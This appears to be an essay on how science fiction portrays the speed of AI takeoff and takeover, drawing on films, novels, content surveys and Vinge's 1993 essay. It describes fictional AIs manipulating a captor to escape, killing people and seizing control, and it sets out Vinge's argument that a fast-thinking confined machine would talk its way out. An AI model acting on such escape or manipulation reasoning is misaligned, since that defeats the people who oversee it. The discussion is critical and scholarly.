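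In *Person of Interest*, about fifteen years pass between Finch's first lessons to the Machine and the end of the story. Samaritan, a rival AI, spends about two of those years trying to take over. The public never finds out about either machine. Having a rival slows Samaritan down, because it has to look for an opponent that can predict its moves. The Machine, meanwhile, has to hide from it. The delay also suits a television network, since a quick win for Samaritan would have ended the series.

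### Conventions that favor speed

Films with little else in common often have a single turning point. Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, finds a moment when machine intelligence takes on a momentum of its own in *The Terminator*, *The Matrix*, *Her* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, where the spaceship computer HAL starts killing the crew. A turning point is easy to film. *Terminator 2* gives the exact minute when Skynet becomes self-aware, but the decades in which Asimov's officials gradually stopped overruling a computer would be very hard to show on screen.

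A small cast also makes the change look sudden, because there are fewer people to notice the early signs. Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014) has four important characters, two of them machines. Nathan, who owns a search company, has built a robot named Ava by himself in a remote house. He brings in Caleb, a young programmer, to spend a week judging whether she has a mind. Ava convinces Caleb that she needs rescuing. Nathan then reveals that the real test was whether she could use Caleb to escape. She and the other robot kill Nathan, and she escapes, leaving Caleb locked in the house.

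*Ex Machina* takes place over about a week, but Nathan had already built and discarded several earlier robots. He works alone, so there are no colleagues, safety team or board to object to what he is doing. Oddly, he also has no competitors. World Literature Today's *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?* (2023) quotes him saying that strong AI had been inevitable for decades and that "the variable was when, not if." If he is right, several other companies should be close behind him, and Ava's escape would be one of many such events.

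Having only one villain also keeps the machine's side of the story simple. A second AI might warn people about the first, compete with it for computers or get in its way, and the writer would have to work out what happened. *World Literature Today* suggests that rebellious AIs stay in people's minds because stories depend on conflict. Helpful ones, such as the robots in *Interstellar*, are harder to remember.

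Takeoffs in fiction are probably fast mainly because the attempt to switch the machine off has to fail. People who have a working switch and know they are in danger will use it within minutes, so the machine has to win before anyone reaches the switch, or at least before anyone realizes that they should. In Brown's story, lightning fuses the switch, and Skynet launches its missiles as soon as its operators panic. HAL is an exception, since an astronaut disconnects him. Slow stories need a different reason for leaving the machine on. The industrialists in Asimov's Society for Humanity spend years trying to switch off the Machines, and they fail because the world's economy depends on them. Economic dependence seems a more believable obstacle than lightning, but it takes a lot of explaining.

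Giving machines human motives also reduces how much a story has to explain. The robots in Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.* are workers who revolt, and Goode notes that the word "robot" comes from a Slavonic word for forced labor. An audience already understands why a slave might rebel, and why he would hide his intentions until the last moment. A machine that disrupts steel production because it has generalized a rule about harm takes longer to explain, and Asimov devotes much of his ending to explaining it.

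### Writing a mind cleverer than the writer

Vinge's first story sold in the United States, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), is about a chimpanzee whose intelligence a computer has enhanced. The obvious sequel would have been about the first human to get the same treatment. Vinge tried something similar, and the reference page *Vinge law* quotes his account of the result. John Campbell, who had written "The Last Evolution" and was by then a magazine editor, rejected the story with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that superhuman characters should stay offstage, or appear only as children or in disguise.

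Yudkowsky later turned this into a rule that characters can't be significantly smarter than their authors. For example, anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, could play just as well by making those moves. But a weak player can still predict that Deep Blue will win. Similarly, a novelist can say that a superintelligence takes over the world without being able to work out how.

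This gives writers a reason to keep takeoffs short. If a takeover lasts ten years, the writer has to work out what the machine does for most of that time, and what the people resisting it do, since they have ten years to try something sensible. Readers will compare both sides' plans with what they would have done. If the takeover lasts a minute, the writer only has to describe the result.

Authors can cheat to some extent when they write characters smarter than themselves. *Vinge law* lists three of Yudkowsky's methods: hide the means of solving a problem in an earlier chapter, give the character only problems that the author can solve, or declare that a clever-sounding plan works. The novelist Larry Niven pointed out that an author can also spend months on a puzzle that a character then solves in seconds, so it is much easier to write a character who thinks faster than the author than one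 who thinks more deeply.

Niven's point also suggests why fictional superintelligence so often looks like ordinary intelligence sped up. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, calls a sped-up human mind "weak superhumanity" and doubts that speed alone would produce the strong kind. He asks whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would produce any human insight. As far as the audience can tell, Samantha in *Her*, who holds thousands of conversations at once, is mostly superhuman in the weak sense.

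SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry collects ways of avoiding the problem. David Marusek's *Counting Heads* (2005) shows the strain of an approaching singularity but stops before the takeoff. Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003) places the singularity well before the story begins. In Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters spend the crucial period in suspended time and come out to find everyone else gone. *Accelerando* tells the story through people the change has left behind, as do earlier books about enhanced human intelligence, such as Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954).

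All of these methods hide the middle of the takeoff. Readers see the world before it, the world after it, or its effects on people who don't understand what is happening. A change that took thirty years can then seem to have happened overnight, even if the author never says so. Stories that use these methods also rarely give an elapsed time, so a table like the one above tends to leave them out.

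### Do writers believe it, or does the story need it?

Writers may depict fast takeoffs because they expect them in reality, as Vinge did. He wrote in 1993 that the change might come "perhaps in the blink of an eye" and would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it. He also said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. His novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, published a year earlier, depicts a takeoff that lasts days.

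Vernor Vinge's belief in a fast takeoff also made him avoid writing about it. In a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, he said he had avoided it through a disaster that sets technology back and through the limits on intelligence in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. That novel does include a takeoff, but it is over by the end of the prologue. The writers who most firmly expect a fast takeoff may therefore show the least of it.

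Few of the other authors have left such clear statements. In the comment signed by Stross, the writer calls himself "something of a skeptic" about AI, but the comment dates from long after the novel and shows little about what Stross thought in 1998.

The other explanation is that stories need fast takeoffs because they have limited space, a few characters and an ending to reach. If so, longer works should have slower takeoffs, since a novel has room for the committees and rival laboratories that a short story has to leave out. If writers only wrote what they believed, length should make no difference, unless writers with different beliefs prefer different lengths.

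The table gives this prediction only weak support. The median is about a day for the five short works, including the novella, and about a month for the five novels. A fairer comparison pairs every novel with every short work. The novel is slower in 15½ of the 25 pairs, counting one tie as a half, and we would expect about 12½ if length made no difference.

That gap is small. If the ten works' times were shuffled at random between the two groups, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear in about 30% of shuffles. With five works in each group, the novels would have to be slower in at least 21 of the 25 pairs for chance to produce such a result less than one time in twenty, the usual standard.

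The result also depends on choices that could easily have been made differently. Campbell's machines can think for decades before they build F-1. If elapsed time is counted from when they first think, as its definition strictly requires, the novels are slower in only 12 of 25 pairs. Adding "Crystal Nights" and "Lena", two short stories that last for years, also brings the share to slightly under half, with the novels slower in 16½ of 35 pairs.

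Date may matter more than length. The four quick short stories all appeared between 1932 and 1965, while "Crystal Nights", "Lena" and the novella all appeared after 2007. Short fiction may have become slower because writers knew more about how people train machines, or because editors tired of surprise endings. The table has no novels from before 1966, so it isn't enough to separate the effects of date and length.

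The films give little support to the idea that a story's form explains the speed of its takeoff. Each lasts about two hours and has room for roughly as much plot as a novella, so by that explanation their takeoffs should be fast. But the takeoff lasts months in *Her* and about two years in *Transcendence*, and only *Terminator 2* has a reasonably quick one.

Also, when the machine never takes over, the clock runs until the end of the story, and novels usually cover more time than short stories whatever they are about. The two groups would therefore differ somewhat even if a work's length had no effect on takeoffs. Excluding works without a takeover would fix this, but only two short stories and three novels would clearly remain.

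Neither explanation fits every story. "The Evitable Conflict" is a short story with a slow takeover, and *Colossus* is a novel with an almost instant one. But a dozen cases can't show which explanation matters more. That would require collecting stories by a fixed rule, such as every AI story in one magazine over twenty years and every AI novel from the same period, and recording how long events take in each before comparing the lengths of the works.

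Comparing different versions of the same story would help even more. The takeoff in *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* became far faster as Williams's first outline grew into a novel, which is the opposite of what the length test predicts. But he said the plot needed the change.

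## What counts of films and books show

Thirteen hand-picked stories can show what kinds of takeoff writers have imagined, but not how common each kind is. Some researchers have collected larger samples and coded every work the same way. They recorded how broadly the machines can think, what lessons the plots suggest and who builds the machines, but not how long takeoffs last. Their results offer some evidence about how takeoffs start and who is there to notice.

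### The most capable machines are on networks

Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, compiled a list of 115 fictional AIs with seven members of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan, six critics and one writer. The group wanted a spread of dates and media, and looked for works with a large social impact, but also accepted obscure ones if the AI was unusual. When several AIs were alike, it kept only the original. The oldest AI on the list dates from 1912 and the newest from 2019.

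Two experts scored each AI on a five-point scale from 0 to 1 for nine traits: friendliness, generality (how versatile it is), consciousness, acting as a crowd, connection to a network, language, learning, physical presence and human shape. An animal-shaped machine, for example, gets 0.25 for human shape. Osawa and colleagues measured how well the scorers agreed using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Kappa was 0.86, which is high. Two people would get the same value if they agreed 90% of the time and guessing would have given 30%: (0.9 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.86.

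Osawa and colleagues then sorted the 115 AIs into clusters based on their scores on nine traits. The distance between two AIs is the square root of the sum of their squared score differences, so two that differ by 0.5 on one trait and match on the rest are 0.5 apart. The sorting starts with each AI in its own group, then repeatedly merges the two groups that can join with the least increase in the spread inside groups. They stopped at four groups and named them.

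| Type | Number | Example | Generality | Learning | Network connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | Astro Boy | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Buddy | 26 | HAL, in *2001* | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | Skynet | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Machine | 18 | The Robot Mother, in "The Mechanical Mice" | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The infrastructure type comes closest to general intelligence in the AGI sense. It has the highest average for generality, and its lead over each of the other types is statistically significant. It also has the highest average for learning, but there only its lead over the simple "machine" type is significant. Its lead over the human and buddy types could be due to chance.

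The network score is the main thing that separates infrastructure AIs from the other types. It accounts for about 58% of the squared distance between the average infrastructure AI and the average human one. Infrastructure AIs were grouped together largely because they are on networks, so their being networked is not a finding. The networked machines also turned out to be the versatile ones, which is more interesting because the method did not require it. This fits the many stories in which a mind appears when somebody connects the computers.

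Infrastructure AIs average 0.82 for friendliness, almost the same as the human type's 0.84, even though the group includes Skynet. Their most common job is managing facilities, which 15 of the 25 do.

The earliest infrastructure AI in the sample is the telephone network in Hoshi's *Voice Net* (1970). Osawa and colleagues infer that writers imagined this type mainly after computers and telecommunications had developed. But networked machines had already appeared in stories by Leinster (1946), Brown (1954) and Clarke (1965), which a rule that prefers originals should have favored over *Voice Net*. Either the experts left these stories out or the stories were classified as another type, so the sample's 1970 date is later than the type's first appearance in science fiction.

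The type seems to become more prominent over time. In the paper's table of dates, it accounts for none of the 12 AIs from before 1946, 14 of the 74 from 1946 to 1995, and 11 of the 29 since then. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the paper's text divides the same 115 works differently, into 14, 64 and 37. They also don't measure how often writers used each type, because a hundred imitations of Skynet would count only once.

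The scores don't measure how fast anything happens. A high mark for learning means that a machine can learn, whether it takes a microsecond or twenty years. The scores also don't record how the machine became intelligent, so an accident, a deliberate project and an awakening could all produce the same nine scores.

### Fast growth and sudden awakening

The designer Chris Noessel counted lessons instead of traits in *Untold AI*, a 2018 series of posts on Sci-fi Interfaces, his blog about technology on screen. He went through a list of films and television series about AI and asked what each one implied people should do about AI now. A work could have several lessons. He tagged each lesson, adding a new tag when none of the existing ones fitted, and ended up with 35 tags.

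The most common lesson in screen stories about AI is that it will be a useful servant, and the second is that evil people will use it for evil ends. "AI will evolve quickly" ranks ninth and "AI will spontaneously emerge sentience or emotions" tenth. These two ideas, the ones most closely tied to a sudden takeoff, are fairly common on screen but are not the main lessons.

Several other lessons match paths that novelists have used. The lesson that AI will need help learning ranks eleventh, just behind the awakening, so a machine that people have to teach is nearly as familiar as one that wakes up by itself. Lessons about uploading rank lower. The lesson that copying minds will have unintended effects is twenty-first, and the lesson that people will willingly copy themselves is thirty-second. The idea that several AIs will keep one another in check is twenty-fourth, which is roughly what one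 would expect if most plots have a single machine, as nine of the thirteen stories in the table of elapsed times do.

The longer wording of the ninth lesson is that AI will evolve too quickly for people to manage its growth, which concerns control as well as speed. A film in which a machine takes over in one night might have only the tag for the third lesson, that AI seeks to subjugate people, or the seventh, that AI is simply evil. Fast takeoffs could therefore be more common than the ninth-place rank suggests. The ranking also doesn't show how many works share each lesson or how far apart neighboring lessons are.

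Noessel did all the tagging himself, so there is no measure of agreement between taggers like Osawa's kappa. He was open about this and called the work "more of a craft than a science". Another viewer could easily rank the tenth lesson above the ninth, but would be much less likely to move useful servants from first place to twentieth, so the broad order is probably more reliable than the exact positions.

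That order differs from what specialists remember. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports interviews with 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 about which AI stories dominate and which are missing. The fictional example they mentioned most often was *The Terminator*, followed by HAL. In Noessel's ranking, AI that seeks to eliminate humans is only fourteenth. Specialists apparently forget helpful robots as easily as other people do, so their impression of what fiction usually depicts is not a good substitute for counting.

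Almost everyone Chubb and colleagues interviewed said that superintelligence belonged in fiction. Many disliked stories about it because they drew attention away from what AI could already do. One scientist didn't expect AI to reach human level, let alone surpass it. Another called the idea that AI could replace people "absolute nonsense". They said this more than two years before ChatGPT was released, and their remarks are evidence of what experts thought then, not of what the stories contain.

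### Machines without makers

Noessel also looked for stories that nobody was telling. In another post on Sci-fi Interfaces, he listed what AI manifestos urge people to do and checked each item against the lessons of science fiction on screen. He found a match for 22 items and none for the other 27.

Many of the general warnings have a match in stories, including those about making an AI's goals agree with ours, keeping it under control and preventing one group from monopolizing intelligence. Far fewer of the practical concerns do. Noessel found no match for making an AI explain its reasoning, giving people a right to human review of its decisions, managing the effect on jobs, getting researchers to cooperate, or finding better ways to measure what AI can do so that we know when it is heading toward danger.

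The missing measurements matter most for takeoff. If an AI improves over several years, people can test it along the way, argue about the results, and perhaps notice in March that it can do things it couldn't do in January. If films leave this period out, their characters will tend not to notice the danger until it is already happening, and viewers won't be able to tell whether the machine became capable overnight or improved gradually without anyone checking.

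Noessel argued that stories about building AI are scarce because building things looks dull on film. The work is slow, repetitive and full of stops and starts, and the result often looks wrong until just before the end, so films shorten it to a montage. The closest to an exception in his survey is *Person of Interest*, which has flashbacks to the Machine's early years. He was less sure why stories about monitoring AI are missing, since they could borrow the form of police and courtroom dramas. He eventually suggested that a writer would have to explain both the AI and its monitor, which is a lot for one film.

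*Who Makes AI?* (Cave, Dihal and colleagues, 2023) examined how the 142 most influential films about AI from 1920 to 2020 portray AI professionals. Only 86 of the films show at least one AI researcher. Of the 116 AI professionals portrayed, 9 (8%) are women, compared with 22% in real life.

If each of the 86 films has at least one researcher, the total of 116 leaves only 30 to be additional team members, so at least 56 of the films have exactly one. This assumes that the total counts a character again for each sequel. If it counts Tony Stark only once for all his films, the teams could be slightly larger. Real AI laboratories employ hundreds or thousands of people.

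A character who builds an AI alone, like Nathan in *Ex Machina*, has no colleagues to object or raise the alarm, and his personal reasons matter more. In Gates Cambridge's *Films entrench gender inequality in AI*, Cave and his colleagues describe male scientists on screen who build human-like AI as emotional compensation, and criticize the portrayal of AI scientists as geniuses.

Some of the people Chubb and colleagues interviewed also said that designers, programmers and operators are often invisible in science fiction. They said this makes the plot look like a contest between people and machines when it may be about people who specified the machine badly. HAL was one of their examples, because it put the mission above the crew's lives.

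Osawa's team recorded roughly how many people or organizations created each AI, and how independent it was, but decided that neither item suited a numerical scale. Their description of how they sorted the AIs into four types mentions eleven traits, so these two may have been included anyway. Including them would have made little difference, since the average score for makers is between 0.15 and 0.24 in all four types.

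### Counting words instead of plots

Two studies used computers to count words, because a computer can read far more text than a person can. These studies are the least useful for learning how fiction depicts takeoff, but they help explain why such depictions are hard to count.

In *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) used keywords about robots and AI to find 113 films in the Internet Movie Database. They collected a detailed synopsis of each, totaling 565 pages. Their software divided the text into short passages and grouped those that shared words. It placed 73% of the passages in six groups.

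| Group | Share of the text placed | Typical words | Main films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonist | 27% | grab, shoot, gun, truck | The *Terminator* series, *RoboCop* |
| Support | 22% | ship, rebel, battle, planet | The *Star Wars* series |
| Relationship | 17% | human, created, future, scientist | *Blade Runner*, *Ghost in the Shell* |
| Production | 14% | must, need, know, suggest | *Interstellar*, *Sunshine* |
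| Rule | 12% | matrix, answer, phone, told | The *Matrix* trilogy |
| Institution | 8% | computer, Soviet, president, military | *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, *WarGames* |

These percentages are shares of text, not films, so a film with a long synopsis counts for more than one with a short synopsis. The two largest groups are about fighting, with the AI as an enemy in one and on the heroes' side in the other. The vocabulary in both mostly describes the action, and a takeoff covered in two lines of dialogue would barely register beside a ten-minute chase. The word "created" is typical of the relationship group, which suggests that origins come up there, but it doesn't show whether a company designed the machine or it appeared by accident.

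Another problem with the list of films is that some of them don't show AI arriving. The *Star Wars*, *Terminator*, *Transformers* and *Alien* series make up 26 of the 113 films, and in *Star Wars* droids are already an ordinary part of life. The list also includes *The Imitation Game*, a film about Alan Turing's work on German codes, which has no AI in it. The number of films about AI is therefore much larger than the number in which AI arrives, and any percentage for fast takeoffs would depend on which is used as the denominator.

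For a master's thesis at Leiden University, *Navigating AI Portrayal in Speculative Fiction (1950-2015)*, Beentjes (2023) applied similar methods to the full text of 39 books. She made two lists of about 70 words each, one related to help and the other to doom. In 27 of the books, words from the help list make up at least 0.10% of the text, or one word in a thousand. (Beentjes gives this as one in a hundred.) Words from the doom list reach that level in only two books.

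These counts are weak evidence that AI in fiction is mostly helpful, because Beentjes checked some of the hits by hand and found that many were wrong. *The Ascension Factor* has the highest score for doom, and one reason may be that it is set on a planet called Pandora, a word on her list because of Pandora's box. In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", where a computer tortures the last five people alive, a neck "supporting" a monstrous head counted as help. Her filter for sentences about AI also made errors, such as accepting "It's a nice town with nice people!" from *The Stepford Wives*.

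She also used a program that scores text as positive or negative, which its developers had trained mainly on social media. In her table, 34 of the 39 books use more positive than negative words in the sentences that the filter picked out. The difference is often tiny. In *I, Robot*, 5.9% of the words are positive, 5.0% are negative and the rest are neutral. She also tracked the scores through each book, and 27 of the 39 end lower than they start.

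Neither kind of score helps much in finding a takeoff. *A Fire Upon the Deep* opens with one of the fastest in fiction, which releases a hostile superintelligence, yet the opening gets a slightly positive score. The score for *2001: A Space Odyssey* starts out negative, long before HAL does anything wrong. A decline towards the end of a story could equally reflect a machine takeover or a failed love affair. To measure elapsed time, someone has to read the story and decide when the machine first became intelligent, a step that word counts are meant to avoid.

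### Which stories get into the samples

| Study | Sample | How works got in | Nearest it comes to takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osawa and colleagues | 115 AIs, 1912–2019 | Experts chose for variety, impact and originality | How general the AI is and whether it learns |
| Sci-fi Interfaces | Films and series up to 2018 | Noessel compiled a list | Lessons about fast growth and awakening |
| Cave and colleagues | 142 films, 1920–2020 | Influence | Whether a maker appears, and how many |
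| Peiro and colleagues | 113 films, none later than 2019 | Database keywords | Vocabulary about creation |
| Beentjes | 39 books, 1950–2015 | Mostly an earlier list, if free to read online | Changes of tone |

In Osawa's sample, the only one with a full breakdown by country, 55 of the 115 AIs first appeared in Japan, 52 in the United States and eight elsewhere. One scholar in Chubb's interviews said that Japanese AI characters are generally not murderous. Osawa's data could be used to test this, since they include a friendliness score and a country for every AI, but the paper doesn't compare the two countries. To explain why film samples lean towards America, Peiro and colleagues cite a 2020 market report in which American films take 69% of the European market and over 92% of their own.

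The samples also differ in medium. Of Osawa's 115 AIs, 93 come from novels and only seven from films, whereas three of the other samples are drawn entirely from the screen. So a difference between Osawa's results and Noessel's might be due to Japan versus America, print versus film, or scoring traits versus tagging lessons, and there is no way to tell which.

A few writers can dominate a small sample. Beentjes took most of her books from a list of 300 works that Cave and Dihal had assembled for an earlier study, using those available on the Internet Archive. Iain M. Banks wrote six of her 39 books, and most of his are set in a civilization that friendly AIs have been running for thousands of years. William Gibson, Peter F. Hamilton, Douglas Adams and the team of Frank Herbert and Bill Ransom wrote three each. Together with Banks, they account for 18 books, nearly half the sample.

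Some famous works also appear in more than one sample. Skynet is in Osawa's sample and Peiro's, *Neuromancer* is in Osawa's and Beentjes's, and HAL is in all three. When two of these studies agree, it may be partly because they counted the same stories. All five samples end before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so they can't show whether writers depict the arrival of AI differently now that they can talk to an AI.

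Selecting stories by fame could bias the counts even if every story were coded correctly. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 stories about the arrival of AI have a fast takeoff, and that sudden catastrophe helps make a story famous, so that 10% of the fast-takeoff stories become famous but only 4% of the others do. That gives 20 famous stories with a fast takeoff and 32 without. A researcher who studied only the famous stories would find a fast takeoff in 38% of them, while the figure for all 1,000 is 20%.

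Whether this is a fault depends on what the count is for. It would mislead anyone studying what writers imagine, because most of their work would be missing. Fame is closer to the right basis for studying public expectations, since a story that few people read can't have influenced many. But the count should then also give more weight to works with larger audiences. Noessel pointed out that viewers have probably spent far longer with Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* who wants to be human, than with the villain of *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, who wants to destroy humanity. He still gave the series and the film equal weight, because measuring screen time would have been a full-time job. Peiro and colleagues had recorded their films' box office takings and could have used them as weights, but a film's weight in their analysis depends on the length of its synopsis.

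## What passed between writers and AI researchers

Showing whether any scientist took an idea from a film requires documents such as interviews, letters and lists of references, not just a count of films. The best evidence is a statement by the person who borrowed the idea. Dates can show that someone could have read a story, but not that they did. Reference works repeat some claims of influence without giving a source.

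Even a first-hand statement may be wrong, because people forget where they got their ideas. Chalmers began thinking about an intelligence explosion as a graduate student in the early 1990s and felt that the idea was his own. He admits that others had probably influenced him, since he already knew *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec that discusses the idea.

### Before Vinge

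Alan Turing is the clearest early case of a researcher citing fiction. In a talk in about 1951, he said that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control, as they do in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. I. J. Good had worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War and may have picked up the idea from him, but that is only an inference from their acquaintance.

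Good remarked that people seldom made his point outside science fiction, so he knew that stories had made it, but he didn't say which ones. The obvious candidate is Campbell's "The Last Evolution", in which a machine builds its own successor. It came out when Good was fifteen. Chalmers calls it perhaps the most notable antecedent of the argument, but an antecedent need only be earlier and similar, and none of this shows that Good read it.

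The word "singularity" was applied to technological change before Vinge used it. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes a 1958 tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann by his colleague Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". This is Ulam's paraphrase, published after von Neumann's death, and it doesn't mention superhuman minds. Vinge thought von Neumann probably had ordinary progress in mind.

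Vinge doesn't say he got the word "singularity" from Ulam. He had used it in January 1983 in an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*, which he describes on his web page *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He also taught mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, as 1/*x* does at zero, so he could easily have chosen the word on his own.

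It is also unclear when Vinge first read Good. He quotes Good's argument in 1993 and credits him with a "Meta-Golden Rule", that you should treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. In his reference list, Vinge says he clearly remembers hearing about the rule in the 1960s but can't find the source, and he asks readers for help. If he remembered correctly, he knew of at least one of Good's ideas by then.

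### From Vinge to the researchers

The exchange is better documented after 1983. Yudkowsky has said he came across the idea of the singularity in Vinge's 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*. Chalmers first saw the word on Yudkowsky's website in 1997.

Vinge and the researchers also argued directly, in a September 1998 debate on the Extropians email list, whose members hoped that technology would let people overcome their biological limits. *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) contains fifteen of the messages. Hanson wrote four of them, and Vinge and Yudkowsky wrote two each. Hanson and Yudkowsky were discussing Vinge's idea ten years before their better-known debate about self-improving AI.

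*A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) includes comments by Bostrom and seven other people. It was published a year before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but one of the contributors, Alexander Chislenko, died in 2000. If the eight wrote at about the same time, Bostrom had been thinking about Vinge's concept for well over a decade when *Superintelligence* came out.

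### Vinge's essay

Vinge wrote his 1993 essay for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. Vinge claims that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Computer hardware has improved at a steady rate for decades and will probably catch up with the brain.
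2. Superhuman intelligence could then arrive by any of four routes. Computers could become intelligent, large networks could wake up together with their users, people could become closely linked to computers, or biologists could improve the human brain. The first three depend on better hardware.
3. A greater intelligence will make faster progress, including progress in creating still greater intelligences.
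4. Nobody can prevent this by law, because every advance in automation gives its owner an advantage. A country that bans it only makes sure that somebody else gets it first.
5. Nobody can reliably control the result either.

Vinge supports the third step with an analogy. Animals adapt only about as fast as natural selection, which has to test everything in the real world. People can imagine the outcome of an action, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. A machine that simulated outcomes even faster would be as far beyond people as people are beyond other animals.

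This is a reason to expect a large change, but not necessarily a quick one. Humans had been imagining outcomes for about 200,000 years or more before anyone farmed.

Vinge argues that people could not keep a superhuman machine confined. He asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. While the captors spend one minute considering a request, the prisoner has nearly two years to plan the next one. Vinge expects that the prisoner would eventually offer some "helpful advice" that leads to an escape. He also rejects built-in rules like Asimov's Laws, because he thinks that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and that competitors would then build unrestricted machines.

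Vinge describes what the world might look like if he were wrong. At a 1992 workshop held by the computer company Thinking Machines, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others thought they might be ten billion times too weak. If computers doubled in power every two years, the smaller gap would take about 20 years to close and the larger one about 66. If the larger gap was the real one, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because people couldn't cope with the complexity of designing it, leading to a golden age in which no machine ever became aware.

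### The stories he cites

Nine of the 30 entries in Vinge's reference list are works of fiction, two of them his own. He mostly uses them as illustrations. He cites Frank Herbert's *Dune* for its law against thinking machines and Michael Swanwick's *Vacuum Flowers* for its nightmare version of humanity waking up as one network. Larry Niven's story "The Ethics of Madness" has the most chilling picture Vinge knows of a mind that has lived so long that it repeats itself like a tape loop. He cites Olaf Stapledon's *Star Maker* as an example from a time when writers could still place such things millions of years in the future.

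The essay would be duller without these stories, but its argument would be much the same, because it rests on Good's reasoning, Moravec's hardware estimates and Vinge's own claims about competition. The claim about speed would lose the most, since Vinge's only example of a transformation that takes hours is Greg Bear's "Blood Music" (1983), in which a biologist alters cells and they become intelligent.

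Campbell isn't on the list, although he edited the magazine that published Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!" in 1966. His documented influence on Vinge was telling him that nobody could write the sequel.

Vinge also suggests why novelists might have noticed the singularity early. Science fiction writers who took technology seriously had to write specific stories about what it would do. As they followed the trends forward, they felt "an opaque wall across the future", and it kept getting closer. If that is right, the writers got the idea by extrapolating from real technology, as a researcher might.

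### Broderick's complaint

Damien Broderick, an Australian novelist and critic who had taken part in the 1998 debate, thought that scholars were giving Vinge too little credit. In *Terrible Angels*, Broderick (2012) singles out Chalmers for this criticism, noting that he had mentioned Campbell as a forerunner. The criticism is a little harsh, because Chalmers wrote in his article that Vinge introduced the term in 1983 and brought it into wider use with his 1993 essay.

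Chalmers replies that very few of the stories Broderick discusses contain an intelligence explosion. He thinks "The Last Evolution" comes closest. Some of Vinge's fiction also has an element of this, but less than one might expect. Most of the other works are about minds greater than ours.

Chalmers and Broderick seem to be giving credit for different ideas. Good published the idea of a loop of machines designing machines before Vinge did, and Campbell had something like it before either of them. Von Neumann apparently said in the 1950s that the future would become unrecognizable. Vinge has a stronger claim to having joined the two ideas, by arguing that we can't foresee the future because minds greater than ours will be making it. Chalmers's article is mainly about the loop, so it makes sense for him to start with Good.

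### Researchers who helped writers

Ideas also passed from researchers to writers. Good and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, both advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, Minsky and Good discover in the 1980s how to grow artificial neural networks automatically through learning.

*2001* has no intelligence explosion, though one of its advisers had published the best-known argument for one three years earlier. HAL is no more intelligent when he kills the crew than at the start, and he never designs a successor. Clarke used the researchers' account of how a machine might learn, and he and Kubrick based the drama on a conflict in HAL's instructions.

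Minsky later wrote a novel, *The Turing Option* (1992), with the science fiction author Harry Harrison. Thieves steal a young researcher's AI and shoot him in the head, and he has to recover and rebuild it. The stolen AI eventually turns up in a robot that kills insects on crops, rather than conquering the world, but one coauthored novel doesn't show what Minsky expected of AI.

Minsky and Vinge knew each other's work well. Minsky wrote an afterword for a 1984 edition of Vinge's *True Names*. In his essay, Vinge uses Minsky's theory that a mind is a society of simpler parts to suggest what a superhuman mind might be like.

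### Berners-Lee and Clarke's telephones

Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", about a telephone network that wakes up, is often cited as an inspiration for the World Wide Web. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Tim Berners-Lee has called the story one of the seeds of his invention, but the entry doesn't cite an interview. History of Information also lists it as an inspiration. Gunawardene (2008), in *Internet Society interviews the web’s inspiration, Arthur C Clarke*, writes that Clarke reacted by saying "Oh dear, what have I done?" and later took pride in the connection.

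In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, Berners-Lee contradicted the claim that "Dial F for Frankenstein" inspired the Web. He said that someone had told him they were afraid the Web would become conscious and take over, and he had asked whether they meant something like that story. Other interviewers then picked up the example. He described the story as a label for that fear and said, "I wouldn't say that it was an inspiration for doing the web." He said he originally wanted the Web to help people design things together by sharing half-formed ideas.

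Time's profile *Tim Berners-Lee* reports that Berners-Lee read Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" in adolescence and remembered its idea of crossing a critical threshold. He was nine when *Playboy* printed the story, so he probably found it in a book. The story gave him a way to talk about the Web, but there is no good evidence that it helped him invent the Web.

| From | To | What passed | Evidence |
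|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | Turing | Machines taking control | Stated by Turing |
| Science fiction in general | Good | Machines that design better machines | Good knew such stories but named none |
| Campbell's story | Good | The same | Dates only |
| Von Neumann | Vinge | The word "singularity" | Dates only, as Vinge cites the remark ten years after using the word |
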